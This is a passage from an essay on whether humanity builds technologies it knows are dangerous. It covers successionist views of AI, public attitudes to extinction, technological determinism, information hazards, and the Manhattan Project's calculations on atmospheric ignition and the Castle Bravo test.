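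Sutton is also trying to build such machines. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, he dismissed large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, as a dead end. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton was founding a company to make an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

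Larry Page, who co-founded Google, reportedly holds a similar view. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark recalls a party at which Page argued with Elon Musk that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and called Musk "speciesist" for favoring humans. Musk has told much the same story. Both men disagree with Page, so they may not describe his view as he would.

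In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026) describes a stronger version of this view from the writer Dan Faggella, who argues that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe something like this. He still thinks there is no scientific reason why humans must always be superior to machines, but he no longer thinks humans should make way for them.

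Even if all four of Sutton's predictions are right, they don't show that anyone should welcome the result, since power has often gone to people nobody should have welcomed. The case for a successor also depends on the machines having lives worth living, and a machine could be extremely intelligent without feeling anything. If the machines did have wonderful lives, it still wouldn't follow that eight billion people should die to make room for them, and Sutton's own ideal of cooperation suggests that people shouldn't have to.

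Torres instead complains that the label "successionism" is too narrow. Many people in Silicon Valley reject it but still want "posthumans" to replace our biological species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of themselves, such as minds uploaded to computers. Some of them would presumably count becoming posthuman as survival.

People who are resigned to an outcome can appear to approve of it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He told Teslo, "It's not my preferred outcome," but he thought nobody could stop it and was more afraid that everyone might die. He is helping to build superintelligence even though he wants humanity to survive.

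### How bad people think extinction would be

Most people have no such theory about humanity's future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 183 Americans, and 78% said human extinction would be bad. The paper then tested whether people think it would be uniquely bad, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody agrees that these go from best to worst. The test is whether people see a bigger difference between no deaths and 80%, or between 80% and 100%.

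Parfit thought the second step was much bigger, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing all of them. In one version of the question, only 23% of British and 19% of American participants who ranked the outcomes as expected agreed with him.

| Version of the question | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 100% of people die | 23% | 19% |
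| 80% or 100% of zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| 80% or 100% of people become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to forget about the future. A one-paragraph reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests many had not thought much about it. Among people whose main cause was reducing existential risk, 86% found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder.

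The majority's answer may still be well reasoned. The first step kills four times as many people as the second, so anyone who counts only the people now alive should think it is the bigger one. Bostrom used this person-affecting view to defend gambling on superintelligence, and people who hold it can still badly want to prevent extinction.

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked again whether extinction would be bad, this time offering "neither good nor bad" as an answer, but did not repeat the comparison. In two American samples and one Chinese one, 66% to 70% said it would be bad, 21% to 27% neither, and 7% to 9% good. Someone who calls extinction good in a survey does not necessarily want to cause it, but a sizable minority apparently doesn't mind the idea.

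Even people who do mind human extinction may not put preventing it first. Coleman and colleagues found that 63% of Americans, when asked about extinction on its own, agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another group, asked to rank it against seven other issues, placed it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes.

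People ranked preventing human extinction low even though they thought extinction was possible. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing it became the top priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15% and 40%. Teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size did not change how they ranked preventing extinction.

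## Whether picturing a danger invites it or prevents it

Schubert and colleagues found that a short reminder about the future can change how bad people think extinction would be, which seems a good reason to describe disasters vividly. But a vivid description may also give someone the idea of causing a disaster, or make a government wonder what its enemies are doing.

Some people think warnings make little difference either way, because once an invention is possible, someone will make it. If they are right, a warning can at most change when it is made. Others think people avoid disasters mainly by imagining them first.

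### "What can be made will be made"

People often credit this rule to the physicist Dennis Gabor, who won the 1971 Nobel Prize for his work on holography. The poet Archibald MacLeish said much the same thing in 1968. Kuhns quotes MacLeish's version in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan's quotations*: "What it is possible for technology to do ..."

Gabor's own book, *Inventing the Future*, is more hopeful. *Invent the Future* (Javed, 2019) quotes him as writing that "we are still the masters of our fate" and that tomorrow will bring only one of an infinity of possible states. TechRadar's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it* reprints a passage in which he adds that inventions keep widening the range of possible futures, "for good or for evil". If so, people never make most of what they could. Gabor did worry about innovation for its own sake, and The New York Review of Books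 mentions his complaints about "compulsive innovation" and "growth addiction". But people can try to treat an addiction, so this claim is weaker than the rule named after him.

The French social theorist Jacques Ellul defended the rule in earnest. He grew up poor in Bordeaux with a father who was often out of work, and when he discovered Marx in 1930, he felt he finally knew why, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1977) likewise looks for causes in a system rather than in anyone's decisions. He writes that "anything that can be done must be done" and thinks human hopes and fears have almost no influence on where technology goes.

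He argues that engineers in every advanced country have similar equipment and similar problems, so they make the same discoveries within months of one another. People can choose among versions of a new technology, but not whether to have it. He thinks even the choice among versions is mostly an illusion. In 1952 France picked a type of nuclear reactor that would keep it independent of America, but by 1969 its government had to admit the mistake and adopt the American type. The reasons people give for building things, such as national defense or profit, are excuses they find afterwards, he says. He points out that socialist countries, which had no capitalists, used the same technologies and created the same dangers.

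This puts Ellul at odds with people who blame rivalry. If the arms race is only an excuse, a treaty that ended it would not remove the urge to build, and a company whose rivals had all stopped would find another reason to continue. Hassabis has said he would probably support a pause if everyone paused, which is weak evidence against Ellul's view.

Ellul's examples don't fully support his claim. The French story shows that a country that wants nuclear power may have little choice of reactor, but not that it has to want nuclear power. He also admits that America gave up its supersonic passenger plane, though he calls such decisions very rare. He wrote that everything happens "as if" technology moved by itself, but he didn't think it was a living force. He wrote that setting voluntary limits would be the one real way to control it, although he thought this ran against the whole system.

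In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) puts forward a more careful version, which he calls the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that as long as scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. People could gain the ability to cross an ocean in a few hours without ever building a supersonic plane. Funding decisions can speed up or delay a capability, but Bostrom expects even a neglected one to arrive eventually, because better instruments and understanding will make it achievable with very little effort. A ban may therefore stop working when a project that once needed ten thousand engineers needs only five.

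He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continued, as would happen under a permanent and successful ban. So the conjecture can't prove that a ban on developing an important capability must eventually fail, because it already assumes that such bans fail.

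The conjecture also sets no date, and Bostrom says that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, since a vaccine is much more useful before the disease than after it. If one invention killed everybody, the inventions that never followed wouldn't refute the conjecture, because it applies only if research continues.

### From a thought to a project

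Gabor, Ellul and Bostrom wrote about what people are able to make. Even if they were right, it wouldn't follow that imagining an invention makes anyone more likely to pursue it. The thought would have to change what somebody does, and *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes several ways this can happen.

He defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. With an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous even without a blueprint. A suitably prepared physicist who hears that nuclear fission could power a bomb might be able to work out the details without further guidance. An attention hazard can exist even when both the idea and the details are already public, because drawing attention to them shows people that they are worth looking up.

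An idea can help an attacker by shortening the search for a way to do harm. Suppose there are 100 equally promising methods, only one works, and each takes a month to test. On average, the attacker will find it after 50.5 months. If a worried expert publishes a list of the five methods that most urgently need a defense, and the working one is on it, the average falls to three months. The list also helps defenders, who would otherwise have to prepare for all 100. But Bostrom observes that as people get better at finding their own worst weaknesses, their conclusions become more useful to an enemy.

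Learning that a weapon works can also persuade a government to build one, even if it learns nothing about how. Suppose a weapon would cost a government $1 billion to develop and would be worth $5 billion to it. The project is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 20%. A government that puts the chance at 10% won't develop the weapon, but it will change its mind if another country's successful test raises its estimate to 50%. A film can't have this effect, because it isn't evidence that the weapon would work in reality.

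The people who build the technology first are therefore the most able to create this second danger. Bostrom suggests that a country with a large military lead may sometimes be safer if it slows its own research. If it can't keep secrets well enough to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its enemies, developing new weapons faster won't increase its lead and will only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner.

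An idea can also become more prominent without anyone learning anything new about it. Investors and ambitious students know of far more ideas than they can pursue, so they may reasonably take other people's excitement about one as evidence that it is promising. Fear can produce as much of this excitement as hope does. An investor who hears a public warning that superintelligence could end the world also hears that some serious people expect it to be extremely powerful.

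The idea of a weapon can lead rival governments to start work on it even if none of them wants it, only because each may suspect that an enemy has already started. The historian G. Pascal Zachary argues in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) that warnings can set off a race for the thing people fear. His example is the letter about atomic bombs that Einstein sent President Roosevelt in 1939. But that letter also urged the government to speed up experimental work, so it was as much a proposal as a warning.

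These four effects call for different precautions. Inspectors who confirmed that no enemy was building a weapon could calm fear of a rival, but they would not stop a terrorist who had read the expert's list. Secrecy might stop the terrorist but make the government more suspicious. It can also backfire, because an enemy who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. When Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former British intelligence officer's memoir that Bostrom calls "rather dull", it became a bestseller.

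Bostrom says studying existential risk could do more harm than good, though "one likes to believe" that it does more good. He doesn't try to measure either in the paper, and he doesn't conclude that people should stop discussing disasters.

### The Torment Nexus

In 2021 the writer and game designer Alex Blechman posted a joke on Twitter in which a science fiction author says he invented the Torment Nexus as a cautionary tale. A tech company then proudly announces that it has built one, inspired by the classic novel *Don't Create The Torment Nexus*.

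The novelist Charles Stross finds this worryingly accurate. In an opinion article for Scientific American, he argues that a few very rich men have mistaken the stories they read as teenagers for a plan, and have more than half a trillion dollars between them to carry it out. Elon Musk wants to colonize Mars. Jeff Bezos prefers giant orbital habitats of a kind designed in the 1970s, and Mark Zuckerberg has spent $10 billion trying to create the Metaverse, a virtual world from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Stross says that novelists like him are entertainers, and that any foresight in their books is accidental. He says they mostly recycle older stories, including their elitism and enthusiasm for colonies, and he thinks the billionaires have absorbed both attitudes without noticing.

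Only the Metaverse is much like the Torment Nexus. Plenty of stories make life on Mars look wonderful, so a reader who wants to go there hasn't missed a warning. But World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) notes that the Metaverse in *Snow Crash* has economic inequality and a virus that can infect a user's brain, and that Neal Stephenson, who wrote the novel, is now working on a real one. The essay suggests that frightening stories about AI warn people against building it but also make it look exciting. The director François Truffaut similarly complained that every war film ends up being in favor of war.

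Stross starts from what billionaires are building and then finds it in old novels. This is too easy, because science fiction contains so many machines that almost any project will resemble one of them. To show that the novels influenced these projects, he would also have to count the machines in them that no billionaire wants to build. He would also need some reason to think that Musk would not have gone into rockets without reading science fiction, since a boy who already likes rockets will probably choose to read about them.

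*Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) makes a similar case about AI, with better documentary evidence. The mathematician Alan Turing listed Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon* among the references for his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. A year later he wrote that people should expect the machines to take control eventually, as in Butler's book. In the novel, the Erewhonians fear evolving machines so much that they destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Butler meant this as a joke about misleading analogies. Heffernan concludes that the fear of superintelligence comes from reading fiction literally, and that it distracts people from the environmental damage the AI industry is doing.

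She seems to be right about where Turing found the comparison. But an idea from a satire can still be true, and Turing had a reason that doesn't depend on the novel: thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. The example also doesn't show that stories bring about what they picture. Reading about a country that gives up its machines didn't stop Turing from working on his, but he may well have done the same work if he had never read the book.

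Fiction and research can also influence each other. Heffernan describes how Stanley Kubrick consulted computer scientists when he made *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and how the film then shaped their field. If researchers later build something that resembles the film, they may be carrying out plans they had before Kubrick consulted them.

### Fear as a source of knowledge

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a case for imagining disasters in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He argued that people often learn what they value by seeing it threatened, just as they may take their health for granted until they fall ill. With a new technology, they can't wait for the threat to arrive, so they have to imagine it first. Jonas called this a "heuristics of fear". It requires people to work out and picture the distant effects of what they are doing, and then to make themselves feel an appropriate fear,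 because harm to people not yet born doesn't frighten anyone automatically.

Jonas added a rule for uncertain cases. When the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to a prophecy of doom than to a prophecy of bliss. He also thought that nobody may risk humanity's existence, least of all to make life better, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He would therefore reject Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery, because a patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while building superintelligence would risk everyone's. On Jonas's view, even 1,400 years of life for each person would not justify that risk.

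This rule is easy to follow when only one choice looks disastrous, but in a race, both building the technology and holding back look disastrous. In 1939, a person who gave the most weight to the prophecy of a German atomic bomb would have tried to build an American one first. Today, an AI developer that says it fears a rival's superintelligence more than its own can use Jonas's rule as a reason to hurry.

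The distant effects are also very hard to picture. The design researcher Don Norman argues in *You can't predict the future by inventing it* that nobody, not even the inventors, can foresee the long-term impact of the most successful inventions. He thinks Gabor was wrong to write that "the future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented". If Norman is right, people who follow Jonas will often fear the wrong thing, like someone who thinks AI is safe as long as it can't launch missiles. They may still do better than people who picture nothing.

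Günther Anders, a friend of Jonas from their student days, thought the main problem was that people can make far more than they can imagine. He called this the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. In *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956), he remarked that we can bomb hundreds of thousands of people but can't mourn them. Someone can grieve for one death and perhaps picture ten, but the feeling doesn't grow to match 100,000, and pressing a button to kill that many takes no more effort. Schraube writes in *Torturing Things Until They Confess* that anyone who studies the human side of technological change will come across Anders's work sooner or later.

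Anders thought the danger came from too little imagination. This lack of imagination might help explain why the Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues thought extinction was possible but gave preventing it a low priority. It also limits what films can do, since a film about the end of the world usually follows only a few characters. Anders wanted people to stretch their imaginations deliberately.

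The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy draws on both men. He thinks people often know that a catastrophe is coming and still don't believe it, because it seems impossible until it happens. In 2002 he proposed a method he calls enlightened doomsaying, in which people treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future and ask what it would take to avoid it. Their picture of that future should be repulsive enough that they want to escape it and credible enough that they act.

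Dupuy knows this sounds contradictory. If people avoid the catastrophe, it was never fixed, and if it is fixed, they are wasting their time. He therefore leaves a little room for doubt, treating the catastrophe as what will happen barring an accident. He is fond of a story by Anders in which nobody takes Noah's warnings seriously. Noah puts on mourning clothes and tells a curious crowd that he is grieving for them, because tomorrow they will all be dead. That evening a carpenter comes to Noah's workshop and offers to help build the ark, so that the prophecy will prove false.

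It matters that the carpenter could respond to Noah's warning by working on the ark. People who believe a disaster is certain and have nothing useful to do about it may give up, or even help bring it about, like the fatalistic lab employee who spoke to Teslo. Warnings can also lose their effect with repetition. Zachary writes in Technology and Society that people have heard so many since 1945 that they risk becoming numb to them.

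### Prophecies that change the outcome

The American sociologist Robert Merton showed how a prediction can help cause what it predicts, or help prevent it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he describes how a false rumor ruins a sound bank. Depositors believe the bank is about to collapse, so they all ask for their money at once, and it fails because it can't pay them.

In 1936, Merton described how a prediction can help prevent what it predicts. Marx predicted that wealth would become increasingly concentrated and that workers would sink deeper into misery. Merton thought that socialists who spread this prediction had encouraged workers to organize, and that their unions then slowed the process. He added that predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on the comet.

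The belief that nobody can stop a dangerous technology may be self-fulfilling, like the rumor about the bank. In a stag hunt between two companies, each would stop if it expected the other to. If both are convinced that what can be made will be made, both build, and the belief comes true. Zachary quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who make a similar point that even if technology does not drive history, influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences".

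When a warning prevents a disaster, the person who gave it looks foolish because the disaster never happened. Jonas thought it would be very unjust to mock alarmists for this, since having been wrong may be their achievement. But no disaster follows a false alarm either, so anyone who wants credit for preventing one needs to show what people did differently because of the warning.

### Objections to technological determinism

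Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. Zachary writes that most scholars of the history of technology reject this view and think social groups shape technology, but that politicians and computer scientists still talk about AI as though it came from outside society.

A standard example is the bicycle. In the 1870s, athletic young men liked bicycles with an enormous front wheel, partly because they were difficult and dangerous to ride. Many other people considered them unsafe. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that whether the design "worked" depended on which group one asked, and that the modern bicycle seems the obvious winner only in hindsight.

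Hindsight is a problem for determinists in general, because people see the technologies that were built and not the ones that weren't. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) points to a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many at the time thought them inevitable. Ellul's evidence of simultaneous invention has a similar weakness. It suggests that one country's refusal won't make much difference if several countries want a technology and have the same tools, but it doesn't show that they all had to want it.

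In *Questioning Technology*, Feenberg (1999) names Ellul among the thinkers he opposes and writes that "we have had enough of generalizations about technological imperatives". He expects people to stop treating machines as beyond democratic control, much as they have stopped treating markets that way.

In *Autonomous Technology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) rejects the idea that technology moves towards an inevitable end, but he also doubts that people choose their technology in any serious sense. He prefers the term "technological drift", in which many inventions interact in ways that nobody planned.

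His best example comes from the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland who took up snowmobiles in the 1960s so they could round up their reindeer in a single operation. The machines had consequences that none of the herders had chosen. The reindeer, no longer used to people, went back to the wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families struggled to pay for the snowmobiles and eventually had to give up herding, and a highly equal society soon had clear winners and losers.

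If Winner is right, people often walk into harm because nobody pictured it, and more foresight ought to help. But he isn't convinced that more research would be enough, because he thinks people misunderstand "choice" and "control". In a later essay that Zachary quotes, he also complains that his colleagues' theories are useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" for present ones. The criticism is fair, since knowing that the Victorians could have ended up with a different bicycle doesn't help anyone stop an AI company.

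### Why thinking of it is not enough

Conceiving of something can't be enough to bring it about. People have imagined far more machines than they could afford to build, and many of their ideas exclude one another, as when two architects design different towers for the same site. Most ideas fail even after somebody takes them seriously. According to a note in Ellul's own book, only one of every hundred chemical substances that researchers study leads to a marketable product.

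A new idea makes a difference only if it reaches someone who wants the thing, can make it, thinks it might work, and wouldn't have pursued it anyway. This makes some warnings much riskier than others. Every company capable of building a superintelligence has already heard of superintelligence, so another film about it won't give them the idea, though it might attract money or make a government more suspicious of its rivals. But there may be thousands of people who are trained to engineer diseases and have never considered using that training to kill. Pointing out a particular method to them could do far more harm.

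The effect of a warning also depends on how many people it takes to build the weapon. Suppose a vivid warning makes 10,000 capable people more careful but gives one of them an idea he wants to use. If the weapon requires a national laboratory, the warning has probably made everyone safer, because he can't build it without the others. If he can build it alone, the warning may have led to disaster.

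It is hard to tell from history which effect is larger. As an invention becomes more feasible, more people warn about it and more people try to build it, so we would expect projects to follow warnings even if the warnings had no influence. Better evidence that publicity invites danger would be a group that had the means and a motive to build something, but ignored the idea until they heard the publicity and then started work. It would help if records showed that the publicity was the reason, or if the group had ignored equally practical ideas that nobody had publicized. Researchers could also run a harmless experiment in which they warn only some people and compare what the two groups then try to find out.

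The best evidence that picturing harm protects people would be a case where somebody wanted a technology and could have built it, but dropped it or made it safer because they had imagined the consequences, before an accident forced them to. Here too the reasons matter, since governments also abandon weapons that are expensive or don't work. A poll showing that a frightening film had made people oppose a technology would be much weaker evidence, unless those people had some influence over whether anyone built it.

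Neither kind of evidence could refute the completion conjecture, because its supporters can always say that people will build the technology later. They may be right, but a warning that delayed a lethal invention by a century would still have protected several generations.

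## Have builders gone ahead knowing the danger?

In 2026 Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, warned that countries racing to build AI might behave like the Manhattan Project, America's wartime program to make an atomic bomb. Zhao wrote that the project's scientists thought the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and tested it anyway.

By the day of the test, the physicists who had done the calculations didn't think the air could burn. If they had, the test would be a strong counterexample to LeCun's claim that people don't build what they know is unsafe. The story is better evidence about how people rule out a danger, and how far anyone should trust them when they do.

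### Whether the air would burn

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley under Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the heat made nitrogen nuclei fuse, the energy they released could make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. The hydrogen in the oceans might fuse in the same way.

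Oppenheimer took this danger seriously enough to cross the country by train and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men discussed it at Compton's vacation home on a Michigan lake, and that Compton later recalled they wanted experiments to settle the matter. Years afterwards, Compton told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, as quoted in Nautilus. By his own account, he would have stopped even with Hitler as the rival.

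Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, had meanwhile worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" and that he thought Teller was soon convinced. Teller then had another physicist, Emil Konopinski, study the problem more thoroughly.

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote the fullest surviving version of the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the test. A nuclear fire can spread through air only if nitrogen fusion in each newly heated region produces energy faster than the region loses it. Electrons cause most of the loss by giving off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen fuses, so the three men deliberately exaggerated the danger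 by assuming, for example, that nitrogen nuclei fuse practically whenever they touch.

Even on these assumptions, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature they considered. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at its narrowest, at about 100 billion degrees, the losses were only 1.6 times the gains. A bomb heats the air to a few million degrees. Heating a large enough ball of air, about 57 meters in radius, to the higher temperature would have taken roughly 100 million times the useful energy of the first bomb.

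The report still ends by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s the government built an accelerator at Oak Ridge to measure the reactions. Alexander Zucker, a physicist who used it, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the measurements were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, plus a bomb of 20 million megatons.

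### Three in a million

Many accounts of the test give a probability. In Buck's 1959 article, Compton says he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Later writers disagree on the number. Horgan gives one in three million, which is nine times smaller, and Freethought Blogs' *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) points out that a newspaper made the same change.

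If Compton did accept a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, he was gambling. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss was around 7,000 lives, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the air. The physics seems to support Bethe. The 1946 report compares two rates of energy flow and contains no probability. Nobody could derive the three-in-a-million figure from it without guessing how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake.

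The bomb went off in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, in the Trinity test. Beforehand, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said this possibility never crossed his mind during the test. He was worried that the initiator, a component he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle.

Bethe may have become more certain over the years. According to Time, he told a Senate committee shortly after the war only that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test in July than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had then been extrapolating further from known facts. At the test, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash last longer than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

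The people who did the calculations believed they had ruled the danger out, apart from a slight doubt that most of them would have been embarrassed to quantify. Compton, who according to Bethe never saw the calculations, may have thought he was accepting a very small risk. In neither case did people go ahead knowing of a serious risk of extinction, and Compton's remark about the Nazis is some of the best evidence for LeCun's side.

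The philosopher Toby Ord is less impressed with how they did it. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), he credits the team with taking Teller seriously, but notes that secrecy kept outsiders from checking the work, so it got less outside review than an ordinary academic paper, and that the people checking it badly wanted the bomb. He suggests that a second team could have worked on the problem independently, and that a "red team" could have argued for stopping. He also doubts that one country, let alone a handful of its scientists, should have decided for everyone that the checking was good enough.

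The Germans had a similar worry, that a chain reaction in uranium might never stop. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could control such a reaction with absolute certainty, and getting no final answer. If Speer remembered correctly, Hitler was not pleased, but sometimes joked that the scientists might set the globe on fire one day, adding that he wouldn't live to see it. His government was one of the two most able to start that fire. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* attributes Germany's loss of interest in the bomb largely to logistics.

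### Why they stayed

Many of the Los Alamos scientists foresaw another danger, a nuclear arms race. The physicist Niels Bohr was telling colleagues in 1944 that the bomb would lead to one between East and West.

Most of them had joined to make sure Hitler didn't get the bomb first. One of them, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, writes in *Rotblat Account* that at a dinner in March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

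Almost nobody else left the Manhattan Project. Some of them may not have known what Rotblat knew. Glenn Seaborg, whose team first isolated plutonium, told the interviewer in IEER's *Always the Target* that he had expected Germany to be the target until it surrendered. But the work continued after Germany's surrender, which came ten weeks before the Trinity test.

When Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, the most common answer was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations would come true, and planned to join the debate over the bomb's use afterward. Others said it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. In Rotblat's view, these groups were the minority with a social conscience, and most of the scientists were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

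Rotblat's exit was more complicated than it looks. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that the British partly pushed him out. They were in a dispute with Groves over foreign scientists, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. After the war, he spent some years teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on Britain's atomic program. Forty years later, he wrote that he wasn't sure he had learned enough to avoid repeating his mistakes in a similar situation.

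Some of those who stayed tried to influence what happened next. Scientists in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which argued against using the bomb on Japan straight away. According to CERN Courier, Compton and Oppenheimer advised the government to go ahead. The dissenters mostly wanted a say in how America used the bomb, and by the summer of 1945 stopping it was no longer an option.

In November 1945, Oppenheimer discussed the motives for building the bomb in a speech to the Los Alamos scientists, which the laboratory has republished as Oppenheimer's *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He mentioned the fear of a German bomb, curiosity and a sense of adventure. Some had argued that the world ought to know what was possible so that it could deal with it, and others that America was the country least likely to let the bomb lead to disaster. He thought there was truth in all these reasons and had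 probably given them all himself. But "when you come right down to it", he said, they had built the bomb because it was "an organic necessity", and a scientist "cannot stop such a thing". Rotblat, also a scientist, had stopped working on it, but one departure could hardly matter to a program that employed one American in a thousand at its peak.

His better-known remark came in 1954, at the hearing that cost him his security clearance. In 1949 he had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Two years later Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work, and the opposition faded. He explained that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it" and argue about what to do with it afterwards. He was defending his loyalty, so he had a motive to present his change of heart as something any physicist would have done. Still, his explanation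 matches the answer Rotblat heard most often.

None of these people wanted to die, and they had little reason to think the bomb would kill them. Their wish to survive gave them little reason to stop, because the danger they foresaw was some years away and depended on what governments did. Stopping would have meant giving up something they wanted very much without visibly reducing the danger.

### When the calculations are wrong

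On March 1, 1954, the United States conducted the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. According to Bostrom, its designers had predicted 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, while Ord gives the prediction as 5.

The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers thought only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, and had removed much of the lithium-7. The remaining lithium-7 released more energy than the lithium-6 did. The blast wrecked many of the instruments, and fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* quotes a congressman on the committee that oversaw the program as saying "you might say it was out of control".

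Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the scientists got this calculation wrong and not the one about the atmosphere. He imagines a world where a nuclear explosion does ignite the air, and the reason is as easy to miss as the lithium-7 reaction was. In that scenario, which he calls "Castle Bravissimo", everything on Earth would have died in 1945.

Castle Bravissimo illustrates what Bostrom calls a type-0 vulnerability, a technology whose discovery accidentally devastates civilization because of a hidden risk. A case counts only if the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had all been cooperating, because they mistakenly thought the benefits outweighed the harms. Castle Bravissimo is an imperfect example, since fear of Hitler might have kept the project going despite a risk that the scientists could see. In a pure case, nobody knowingly accepts the danger, and the wish to survive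 offers no protection because nobody thinks survival is at stake.

Castle Bravo showed that physicists could make a major error in calculations like those done before Trinity, even after spending longer on them and knowing more. Ord says we should want the chance of such an error to be below 1%. But the lithium mistake at Castle Bravo multiplied the yield by two and a half, while the first bomb fell short of what igniting the atmosphere required by a factor of about 100 million. The error to fear was a missed reaction, and Wiescher and Langanke point out that the 1946 report did miss one, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. That reaction does not ignite the atmosphere, though nuclear tests had doubled the share of radioactive carbon in the air by the 1960s.

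In 2010 Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg turned this worry into a general argument about very small risks. When experts say that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, they mean that it has that chance if their reasoning is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the experts' reasoning contains a serious flaw, and a one in ten thousand chance of disaster if it does. The chance of a disaster that their reasoning missed is then one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' figure. Below a certain point, a smaller estimate from the same experts adds almost no information, and a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions is more useful.

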